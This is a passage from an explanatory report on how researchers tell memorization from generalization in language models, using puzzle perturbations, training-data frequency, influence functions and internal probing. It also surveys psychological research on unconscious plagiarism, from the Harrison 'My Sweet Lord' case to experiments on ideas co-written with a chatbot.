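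Morris and colleagues concluded that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found a different order. They trained models on an artificial language with 60 tokens, in which every sentence has six tokens and follows one of two patterns. Encoding a sentence takes 35.44 bits for a model that treats every token as equally likely, and 20.93 bits for one that knows the grammar perfectly but no particular sentences. Knowing the grammar can therefore reduce the encoding by at most 14.51 bits per sentence on average, and any larger reduction on the training sentences must come from information about those sentences.

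Early in training, the savings on training sentences and unseen sentences rose together toward 14.51 bits. Later, the larger models exceeded that figure on the training sentences, while their predictions of unseen ones got worse. Generalization therefore began well before the models ran out of capacity, at least in this simple language. Wang and colleagues could calculate the 14.51 bits exactly because they had written the grammar. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for real English text, so researchers have to estimate it with another model.

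## What is the evidence that a model generalized?

A model that has not copied an answer may have guessed it or used a shortcut that works only on familiar cases, so researchers need positive evidence that it learned a rule. They test whether its answers stay correct when a problem changes, identify which training documents made those answers likely, and look for the steps of the calculation inside the model.

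### Altered problems

A student who has memorized the answers to a practice exam will do badly if the teacher changes the questions slightly. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to test language models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

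Suppose Ann claims that Ben is a knave, and Ben claims that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her claim would be false and Ben would be a knight. His claim would then be true, making Ann a knight, which contradicts the assumption. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead claims that at least one of them is a knave, Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight.

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles, changes one statement or part of a statement, and makes sure that the new puzzle has a different answer. A model that repeats a stored answer will therefore get the changed puzzle wrong. They calculated a memorization score:

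memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.40. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is evidence of reasoning only if the model also solves most of the original puzzles.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles with two to eight people, mostly using 1,000 puzzles of each size. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorization score reached about 0.5. But the models also got better at puzzles they had not trained on, including puzzles with more or fewer people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none before training. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 combinations,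 so guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time.

Memorization and reasoning can therefore increase together. Suppose a model solves 30% of its training puzzles early in training and fails 80% of those when they are changed, for a memorization score of 0.24. Later it solves 90% and fails half of those when they are changed, for a score of 0.45. The score has risen, even though the model now solves 50% of those puzzles after a change, up from 20%. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 8B.

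Llama 3 8B also improved on new puzzles after training on puzzles whose answers were all wrong. It can't have done so by storing complete answers, since none of them were right. But a wrong answer to a five-person puzzle might still identify three of the people correctly, and the model may have learned from those parts. GPT-4o mini, trained on five-person puzzles, improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

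A model can fail a changed problem for reasons other than memorization, but the memorization score counts those failures as memorization too. In one version of the test, the puzzle states that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models solved almost none of these, and the memorization score for Llama 3 8B was about 0.8. The model may have relied on the usual idea of a knight as honest, which it could have learned from thousands of stories, rather than on a stored answer to that puzzle.

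These results are from 2024, when most models could not solve the puzzles without extra training. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best models solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 86% of eight-person puzzles and 67% of 18-person puzzles, which have 262,144 possible combinations.

### Problems that are new to the model

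A changed puzzle may still resemble one the model has stored. Researchers can reduce this risk by using tasks created after the model's training cutoff, or tasks whose solutions are secret.

The ARC-AGI tests require a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Later models have scored much higher.

If the test puzzles are not in the training data, a model can't get a high score by recalling stored answers. But developers can still train a model on similar puzzles. A high score then shows that the model can solve new puzzles of that type, but not how far the skill extends beyond them.

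### Frequency in the training data

Correct answers to new questions don't reveal what the model learned them from. One approach is to check whether its answers follow the counts of words and phrases in the training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took questions and answers from standard tests and paired phrases with related meanings, such as an English phrase and its French translation. They then counted the pairs in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and calculated:

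P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

The researchers ranked the pairs by this figure and by the probability that a Pythia model gives the answer phrase, then measured how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. This correlation is the distributional memorization mentioned at the start of the report.

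The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions, where it was above 0.35 and increased with model size. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it was generally higher for questions that mainly require knowledge than for those that require reasoning, and it fell as the models got larger. The correlation was not significant for translation or GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

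The quiz result shows that the models' answers depend on how often facts appear in the data, but it doesn't prove copying, because a model can also learn a common fact from paraphrases.

A low correlation doesn't prove generalization either. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, but a model that answers at random would also show no correlation. This seriously weakens the GSM8K result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems. Translation provides better evidence, because larger models translated more accurately and also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in any training document.

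The researchers also used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions for two of the tests, making the wording either more or less common in the training data. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of the quiz questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the uncommon wording. It solved 2.5% of the math problems with the common wording and 3.1% with the uncommon wording, but these scores are too low to support a conclusion about reasoning.

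Results also depend on how researchers count. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a version of the measure that predicts each token from the longest run of preceding text that occurs in the training data. That version can miss a link between two phrases that are far apart on a page. When Wang and colleagues tried both versions, the one based on paired phrases matched the models' probabilities at least as well on the quiz and exam questions.

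### The documents behind an answer

Counterfactual influence, described earlier, measures the effect of a training document by comparing models trained with and without it. For large models, researchers instead estimate this effect from a single trained model with influence functions:

influence of a document on an answer ≈ gᵀ(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g is a gradient, which lists how the loss on a text would change if each parameter changed slightly. The influence is usually positive when the same parameter changes would make both the document and the answer more probable. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the parameters move in different directions. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less weight to directions in which a small move would quickly worsen predictions on other texts.

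In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

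For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. For reasoning questions, the figure was 7.4%, even counting cases where the steps appeared in separate documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30% for factual questions and zero for reasoning questions.

The researchers searched part of the sample and found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. These documents did not rank in the top 500, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not absent from the top 500 simply because the sample lacked them.

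The documents that did rank highly often explained a method. The slope of a line through two points is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance, or (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Documents that give this procedure as code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one.

Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. They found no such correlation between most factual questions. The correlation also mostly disappeared for questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, so similar wording can't account for most of it. Some of it does seem to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

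Two common documents that demonstrate the slope formula can teach the same rule, whereas a page about Mount Everest helps little with a question about a library. We would expect this if the models learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. But the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, because ranking all the data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The models might therefore have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic and note that the documents they found were clearly relevant.

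Also, influence functions only estimate how a model would behave if it had not been trained on a document. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model with the sentences that contain it and one without. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they tested whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

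The sentences with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. How often they contained it depended on the task, the model and the estimation method. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and one of the methods was closely related to the one Ruis and colleagues used. An influential document may therefore share a topic or format with the question without being the source of the skill. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both rankings.

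Researchers can also get direct evidence of generalization by removing every example of a pattern from the training data and testing whether the model still learns it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" does not ordinarily go with a plural noun. The models still learned to prefer this construction to incorrect versions, apparently from related constructions that remained in the data.

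Models don't always generalize. Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to models' training data. The models learned how to use a word when the data contained direct examples of the relevant grammar, such as the invented word followed by "loves herself". They failed to generalize when the evidence was indirect, with other words in between.

### Proofs of open problems

A model that proves an open conjecture can't have copied the finished proof, because nobody had written one. Its training data may still have contained parts of the proof, such as known techniques, but using these to build something new is itself a form of generalization. To find out how much of the argument is new, mathematicians would need to compare each step with earlier work.

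A single proof also doesn't show how reliably a model can produce others. A company can run many attempts and use a proof checker to discard the ones that fail. A proof found this way is evidence of what the model can achieve with repeated attempts and a checker.

Establishing where a method came from can be even harder. A model can learn a method from training data, receive it in its instructions or work it out. Researchers who have heard of a promising approach can also direct the model's search toward it, even if the model has stored nothing about it. Retraining the model without certain data would test only whether the method came from that data. To rule out instructions or guidance from researchers, investigators would need records of what the researchers knew and what they told the model.

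### Memorized answers that depend on reasoning

Researchers can also look inside a model for the steps of a calculation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them wrong answers. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be listed as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the correct answer, so the model could produce the wrong answer only by memorizing it.

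The model trained on at most 0.25% of the 16 million possible pairs of numbers in the range used. By the end of training, it answered almost all new sums correctly. It also reproduced nearly all the wrong answers from its training data.

The model had learned to add before it memorized the errors. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never trained on the correct answers to those sums. At about step 5,000, it began to give the memorized answers instead.

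Du and colleagues then examined the fully trained model using the logit lens. A model processes its input through a series of layers, and the logit lens applies the final output step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict at that point. On the sums with wrong answers, the prediction just before the final layer matched the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model was still calculating the correct answer, at least in part, before replacing it with the memorized one.

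A second task tested whether the memorized answers depend on such calculations. The researchers trained another small model on invented facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The model also had to answer questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It has to identify Drew first to work out the answer, but would not need to do so to repeat a memorized wrong answer.

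When Du and colleagues removed the information about the connecting person from the model's internal state, the model became worse at working out answers to new questions and, to a lesser extent, at reproducing the memorized wrong answers. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on the steps the model uses for reasoning.

Memorization seems to depend on generalization more than the reverse. In the addition model, the researchers replaced the activity of units in the later layers with the activity those units had earlier in training, before the model memorized the errors. The model lost most of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly. The replacement had undone small changes that memorization made to parts of the model that already performed addition.

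These models are tiny, and the order of learning can differ. In grokking, a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Memorizing a wrong sum also differs from memorizing a page of a novel, because no correct calculation would produce the page.

### Removing memorization from a larger model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) studies verbatim memorization in OLMo 2 7B. It uses curvature to find the parts of the model that many texts share.

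The loss on a memorized text usually rises sharply when the parameters move in certain directions, because a small change is enough to spoil an exact continuation. But those directions differ from one text to another. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for 999 others has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that supports ordinary grammar might have a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is 2. Averaged over many texts, the directions involved in memorization therefore look flat, while shared ones remain curved.

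The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from parts of three of the model's layers. They had selected passages so that the original model could recite almost all of them. After the edit, the model recited only 3.4% of the passages from its training data exactly, and only 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings.

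They then tested how much of its original performance the edited model retained on different kinds of task.

| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning does not need most of what the model uses for recitation. Factual questions fall between reasoning and recitation, depending on the type of fact. The model lost little of its knowledge of common facts, such as the largest city in a country, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

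The drop in mathematics is harder to explain. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost stored answers to simple sums, or a precise method of calculation that only arithmetic uses. Such a method would look flat on average for the same reason that memorization does. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

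Removing the flat directions also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers suspect that memorized passages could return after further training. Their method also describes groups of texts, not single ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit with a different kind of curvature, which measures how the loss changes when the input changes. This measure could indicate when an image model had begun to memorize, but not how often the model copied a particular image.

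### Increasing the pressure to memorize

Instead of removing memorization from a finished model, Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tried to add more of it during training. They combined the usual loss with a second one:

training loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss enlarges the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens before turning the scores into probabilities. This pushes the model harder to score the correct token well above the others. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and higher values add pressure to memorize.

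The researchers trained versions of six models, with between 82 million and 27 billion parameters, at different values of α. From each of five standard tests, they inserted 50 questions into the training data several times and held out another 950. As α rose, accuracy on the inserted questions increased in all 30 combinations of model and test, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For example, DistilGPT2's accuracy on one set of held-out science questions was 43.6% with α at 0 and 43.1% with α at 1.

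Increasing α generally had a stronger effect on larger models. Averaged over the five tests, moving α from 0 to 1 raised accuracy on the inserted questions by about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest.

This shows that models can memorize more answers without getting noticeably better or worse at new questions of the same kind. It does not show that the two abilities use different parts of the model, because Zhang and Emami measured mainly the model's answers. The added pressure also affected more than memorization. As α increased, ten continuations generated from the same prompt became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.37 to 0.53. Even the models with α at 0 had memorized part of their data, because ordinary training also produces some memorization.

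### Whether the findings conflict

Du and colleagues found that memorization relies on the same internal steps as reasoning, while Merullo and colleagues removed most recitation and left logical reasoning almost unharmed. Both can be true if memorization depends on general abilities but not the other way around. To recite a novel, a model needs much of the machinery it uses for any English sentence, plus adjustments that apply only to that novel. Damaging the shared machinery would affect both recitation and general abilities, but removing the adjustments would mainly affect recitation. The addition model behaved this way when Du and colleagues restored its earlier activity.

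The results for arithmetic are harder to reconcile. The small addition model could still add after losing its memorized answers, but OLMo 2 7B got worse at arithmetic as well as recitation. The small model only did addition, so every training example used the same machinery. In a general language model, arithmetic is a minor activity, and a method that works for any pair of numbers could still occupy directions that most texts never use. Flat directions therefore don't prove that a model has memorized its answers. Testing it on sums it has never trained on would be more informative, as long as there are far too many possible sums for it to have stored them all.

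## How do people come to present remembered ideas as their own?

People can also reproduce something from memory while believing they are inventing it. The copyright owner of "He's So Fine", a 1962 song by the Chiffons, sued the former Beatle George Harrison over his 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), the federal judge Richard Owen ruled that Harrison had copied the earlier song without knowing it.

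Both songs are built around the same two short phrases. Sol-mi-re occurs four times in each. Sol-la-do-la-do then occurs four times in "He's So Fine" and three times in "My Sweet Lord", which has a different passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. The harmonies are identical, and both songs add the same grace note (a brief ornamental note) the second time the longer phrase occurs. Neither phrase is unusual by itself, but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across another song that used them in this sequence.

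Harrison knew "He's So Fine", which had been a hit in England for seven weeks in 1963. He remembered playing two chords backstage in Copenhagen and singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. But he could not say exactly how the disputed notes came about at a London recording session about a week later, or whether the singer Billy Preston had suggested some of them. Owen concluded that Harrison had tried various combinations and settled on one that pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked". Under copyright law, such copying is infringement even if it is unintentional.

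The close match and Harrison's familiarity with the song make coincidence unlikely. The finding that he copied it unknowingly is less certain, because it rests on his testimony and Owen's assessment of it. *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (Plagiarism Today, 2018) notes that almost every story of this kind has other possible explanations. Psychologists therefore study unconscious plagiarism in experiments, where they can record who came up with each idea.

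### Inferring the source of a memory

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the source monitoring framework in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Gingerich and Sullivan reviewed two decades of research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) and judged the framework the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism.

Because memories usually have no source label, people infer where they came from using several kinds of clue. Suppose Maria remembers a suggestion that her office should hold its meetings outdoors, and wonders whether it was hers. She may recall a colleague's voice (perceptual detail) or that the suggestion came up over lunch (context). She may also recall considering several possibilities before settling on this one. Such traces of mental effort suggest that the idea was her own, because thinking of an idea usually takes more effort than hearing one.

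These clues can mislead. Memories of imagined events typically contain less detail about sights, times and places than memories of real events, and more about the thinking involved. But the two kinds overlap, and Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* points out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. A sensible rule will therefore sometimes give the wrong source, so in this account correct and mistaken judgements come from the same process.

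When a mistake would have serious consequences, people are more likely to check their quick first judgement against other things they know. For example, a man may clearly remember seeing a friend at a party, then realize that the friend was out of town that weekend. This checking takes time and attention, so people make more errors when they are short of either.

People can come to present someone else's idea as their own in two ways. They may know that the idea is old but wrongly remember having thought of it, which is an error of source memory. Or the idea may come to mind without seeming familiar, so they take it for a new one. If Owen was right, Harrison made this second kind of mistake with an old tune.

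### The three-stage procedure

Alan Brown, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, and his student Dana Murphy tested for both errors in 1989. Most later experiments have used a version of their procedure, which Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, describe as follows:

1. Generate: the members of a group take turns to produce ideas, such as examples of a category.
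2. Recall own: each person tries to recall the ideas they contributed and to leave out everyone else's.
3. Generate new: each person tries to produce further ideas that nobody in the group has given, including themselves.

Brown and Murphy found errors in 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today. A summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), says that 75% of participants made at least one error when they recalled their own ideas, and 70% did when they generated new ones. The two sets of figures are compatible because each person gives many answers. If someone gives 16 answers and each has an 8% chance of being an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%. Nearly all the errors repeated other people's ideas, and few participants repeated their own. However, participants had to give a fixed number of answers in the recall stage,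 so some of the errors may have been guesses.

Marsh and Bower replaced the group with a computer in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993). Participants took turns with it to find words in four puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. Some of the repeats may have been coincidence, since each puzzle contains a limited number of words.

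Marsh and Bower explained the errors with one factor, the relative strength of a memory. People usually remember ideas they have produced better than ideas they have only heard or read. They might therefore take a strongly remembered idea to be their own, a more weakly remembered one to be someone else's, and a very weakly remembered one to be new. On this view, people would claim another person's idea as their own if anything made their memory of it strong enough.

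### Delay, attention and similarity

People become more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own as time passes. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people name examples of categories such as sports and kitchen utensils, then tested their memory after a day and again after a week. In one version, 19 people listed their own answers and their partner's in separate columns. Of the partner's answers that they recalled, they put 9.4% in their own column after a day and 22.1% after a week.

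The same people also made the opposite error more often over time, crediting 6.3% of their own answers to their partner after a day and 17.2% after a week. Other participants tried to recall only their own answers or only their partner's, and those recalling their partner's made about twice as many source errors. People remember their own answers better, so more of those come to mind whichever list they are trying to produce. Unconscious plagiarism therefore need not involve a tendency to take credit for other people's ideas.

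A delay might increase errors by bringing more wrong answers to mind or by making people worse at rejecting them. To separate these explanations, Hollins and colleagues asked participants to report every answer that came to mind and mark which ones belonged on the list. The extra errors after a delay arose entirely because participants were worse at rejecting wrong answers.

People also check less well where their ideas came from when they are busy thinking of new ones. In experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997), small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to write down four new ideas on each topic. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports that about 20% of these ideas repeated ones from the first session. The researchers then showed the same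 people a list of old and new ideas and asked who had contributed each one. The plagiarism rate in this test ranged from below 1% to a few percent.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the 20% is a share of the ideas people produced, while the later test used a list that the researchers supplied. But the large gap suggests that people often had enough information in memory to recognize a repeated idea and did not use that information while trying to be creative.

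In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999), Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found three further influences on how readily people claimed someone else's responses as their own: perceptual similarity, distraction, and the context in which people tried to remember. The source monitoring framework predicts these effects. If two sources look or sound alike, memories of them contain similar details, and a distracted person has less attention for telling the sources apart.

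### Taking over a pattern

People can also copy a pattern shared by several examples without repeating any one of them. Marsh and colleagues told students that a computer program was inventing new words to replace everyday ones, and showed them its words for six members of a category. For some students, the words in each category followed unstated rules. For instance, all the words for fruit had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. The researchers then asked the students to invent words for two more members of the category without using any aspect of the examples.

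Their words still tended to follow the rules, both immediately and after a delay. In another experiment, students could list the features they were supposed to avoid, so simple forgetting does not explain the result.

Tenpenny and colleagues reported in 1998 that people did not copy whole invented words in a similar task. Together, the experiments suggest that examples can influence what people invent even when people don't repeat any of them. In a language model, this would count as generalization. The three-stage procedure would not detect it, because it counts only repeated ideas.

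### Improving another person's idea

In the experiments on delay and attention, people usually met each idea only once. Perfect and Stark point out in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012) that in real disputes, the accused person has often spent a long time developing the idea. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), Stark, Perfect and Newstead studied this by adding a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure. After the group generated ideas, participants imagined and rated a quarter of them, thought of improvements to another quarter, and heard another quarter again.

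Perfect and Stark used a similar design in 2012. In their first experiment, groups of four students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student contributed four ideas for each object, which made 64 ideas in all. The students then did one of four things with each idea:

- rate how easy it was to imagine and how effective it would be
- write three improvements that would make them more likely to use it themselves
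- write three improvements that would make an older adult more likely to use it
- nothing further, so that the idea served as a control

Each treatment applied to a quarter of the ideas. A week later, the students tried to recall the ideas they had contributed and then wrote four new ones for each object. The second experiment was the same, except that the students suggested improvements to their course, their university's facilities, the city center and student life. Twenty-seven students completed the first experiment, and 29 completed the recall test in the second. The table gives the share of recalled ideas that came from someone else.

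| Treatment of the idea | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved for the student's own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved for an older adult | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving another person's idea roughly doubled the error rate, while imagining it made no significant difference. The percentages don't mean that students claimed a third of all the ideas they improved. In the first experiment, each treatment covered 12 ideas from other people. On average, a student claimed 1.37 of the 12 ideas they had improved for personal use (about 11%) and 0.26 of the 12 control ideas (about 2%).

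These results are hard to explain by memory strength alone. In the first experiment, students correctly recalled an average of 1.4 of their own four control ideas, 2.4 of those they had improved for their own use and 2.8 of those they had imagined. Imagining strengthened memory at least as much as improving did. If a stronger memory made an idea seem like one's own, imagining should have produced about as many false claims as improving. Students claimed slightly more of other people's ideas after imagining them, an average of 0.50 compared with 0.26 for control ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant and was far smaller than the effect of improving.

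Repetition is a further test because it should strengthen a memory. In *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism* (2005), Stark found that imagining ideas again did not lead people to claim more of them as their own, but improving them again greatly increased false claims. Perfect and Stark cite a later experiment in which people who improved ideas twice claimed up to 13 times as many ideas as in the control condition.

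Perfect and Stark argue that people claim ideas they have improved more often than ideas they have only imagined because they judge an idea's source by the mental effort they remember. Improving an idea takes much the same kind of thinking as coming up with it, so people who later remember that thinking may take it as a sign that the whole idea was theirs. Imagining an idea leaves mostly visual details, which are easier to distinguish from the effort of invention.

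People do not seem to claim ideas they have improved because the ideas have become more detailed or seem better. People who imagined ideas that someone else had already improved claimed no more of them than of control ideas, even though the improved ideas were richer in detail. The researchers also told participants that a panel of judges had rated the ideas, although they had assigned these ratings arbitrarily. The ratings had no effect, whereas people claimed more ideas when they had made more improvements to them. Personal relevance does not explain the result either, since improving an idea for an older adult had almost the same effect as improving it for oneself.

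People may also deliberately claim an idea they have improved because they regard it as partly theirs, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the errors. Researchers asked for the ideas people had originally contributed, and the effect persisted when they paid people to avoid errors and when they asked directly who had thought of each idea. The role of mental effort is still an inference from the pattern of errors, because the experiments did not measure what people remembered about their own thinking.

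Neither imagining nor improving made people repeat more old ideas when they tried to generate new ones. In the first experiment, students repeated an average of 1.23 control ideas and between 0.38 and 0.73 ideas from each of the other groups. In the second, the treatment made no significant difference. Across all four groups, about 18% of the supposedly new ideas in the first experiment and 12% in the second were repeats.

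To avoid repeating an idea, people only have to recognize that it is old, and any extra thinking about it can help them do that. Perfect and Stark accept that memory strength may explain why people repeat old ideas as new, but they reject it as an explanation of why people claim others' ideas when trying to recall their own. Other influences also affected the two errors differently. For example, a partner's supposed expertise affected how often people repeated old ideas as new, but not how often they remembered the partner's ideas as their own.

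### Ideas from a chatbot

A chatbot can now take the place of the other people in the group. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as how a company could help its employees avoid scam emails. For each problem, participants listed five ideas of one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences.

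About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that were new to them. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot, then answered the same question about the sentence. The table shows the estimated probability of a correct answer.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
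|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants wrote their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot condition, they later credited the idea to themselves about 60% of the time. This resembles the idea-improvement effect, since writing the sentence took some of the same effort as thinking of the idea.

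But during the memory test, participants saw only the sentences, not the original keywords, and 58% mentioned writing style as a possible clue. Someone who recognized a sentence as their own might have assumed the idea was theirs too, without remembering any mental effort. This could also explain why participants often credited their own ideas to the chatbot when it had written the sentence. The experiment had no human partners for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people confuse their ideas with a chatbot's more often than with another person's.

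The participants' confidence barely reflected these errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 when they had worked alone throughout and 80 when they had written their own sentences about the chatbot's ideas, although their accuracy was far lower in the second case. There, confidence did not help to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that writing tools should record what the AI contributes, because people who later have to disclose it may honestly misremember.

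## How do psychologists separate copying from coincidence and guessing?

Two people who have never met may both answer "horse" when asked for a four-legged animal. If one of them had heard the other's answer, a researcher counting repeated answers would record unconscious plagiarism, even if memory played no part. People may also repeat an idea because they have run out of better answers, or claim one as their own because they are guessing whose it was. Psychologists use several experimental designs and calculations to separate these cases from copying.

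### Coincidence

Researchers can estimate how often coincidences occur by testing people who never heard the ideas. Brown and Murphy, who devised the three-stage procedure, gave some people the final test without the earlier group session, then scored their answers as if they had attended one. *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism* (Lange and Hollins, 2017) reports that these people still made many apparent source errors, all of which must have been coincidences. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that people who had attended a session repeated others' ideas more often than chance would predict.

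Only the difference between the two rates is evidence of memory. Suppose 9% of the new answers from people who attended repeat someone else's idea, and 5% of the answers from people who did not attend happen to match one. The effect of attending is 4 percentage points. Researchers subtract in the same way when they compare IN and OUT models.

With people, the difference can understate the influence of memory. Someone who remembers that "horse" has already been said will leave it out, while someone who was absent has no reason to. Hearing an idea can make a person both more likely to think of it and more likely to reject it, and the 4-point difference is the net effect.

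A baseline can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In one of Marsh and colleagues' experiments, students read six real names of pastas, painkillers or chemical elements and then made up new ones, with instructions not to copy any aspect of the examples. About 33% of the new names had an ending typical of the category, such as -ium for an element, but so did 17% of the names made up by students who had read no examples. About half of the apparent copying may therefore have come from what students already knew about such names.

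### Invented examples

Coincidences are common in a category such as four-legged animals because the same few members come to everyone's mind. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny et al., 1998) reduced this problem by using invented words. These work like canaries because people are very unlikely to produce them by chance. Participants read and produced real examples for some categories, and read and made up words from an imaginary alien language for others. They then tried to recall their own examples and to produce more. They were told to give truly original answers, not just ones that nobody had given during the experiment.

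Participants repeated real examples more often than chance would predict, but they did not repeat the invented ones. They still had some memory of the invented words, however. In a perceptual identification test, which measures how easily people can identify words that are hard to see, they did better with invented words they had encountered before.

Tenpenny and colleagues concluded that people may rarely plagiarize by accident when they are trying to produce something truly original. Hearing a familiar word such as "horse" may make it come to mind more easily, but reading an unfamiliar word once does not lead people to reproduce it. If the same is true of melodies and stories, people should rarely copy a distinctive work by accident, and some supposed cases may be coincidence or deliberate copying.

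But identifying a word is easier than producing it. When Marsh and colleagues gave students English words as cues and asked them to recall the matching invented words they had recently studied, the students recalled only about 2%. People are unlikely to reproduce by accident what they can't recall on request. George Harrison, in contrast, knew a song that had been a hit for weeks. A closer test of his situation would expose people to original material many times before asking them to create something.

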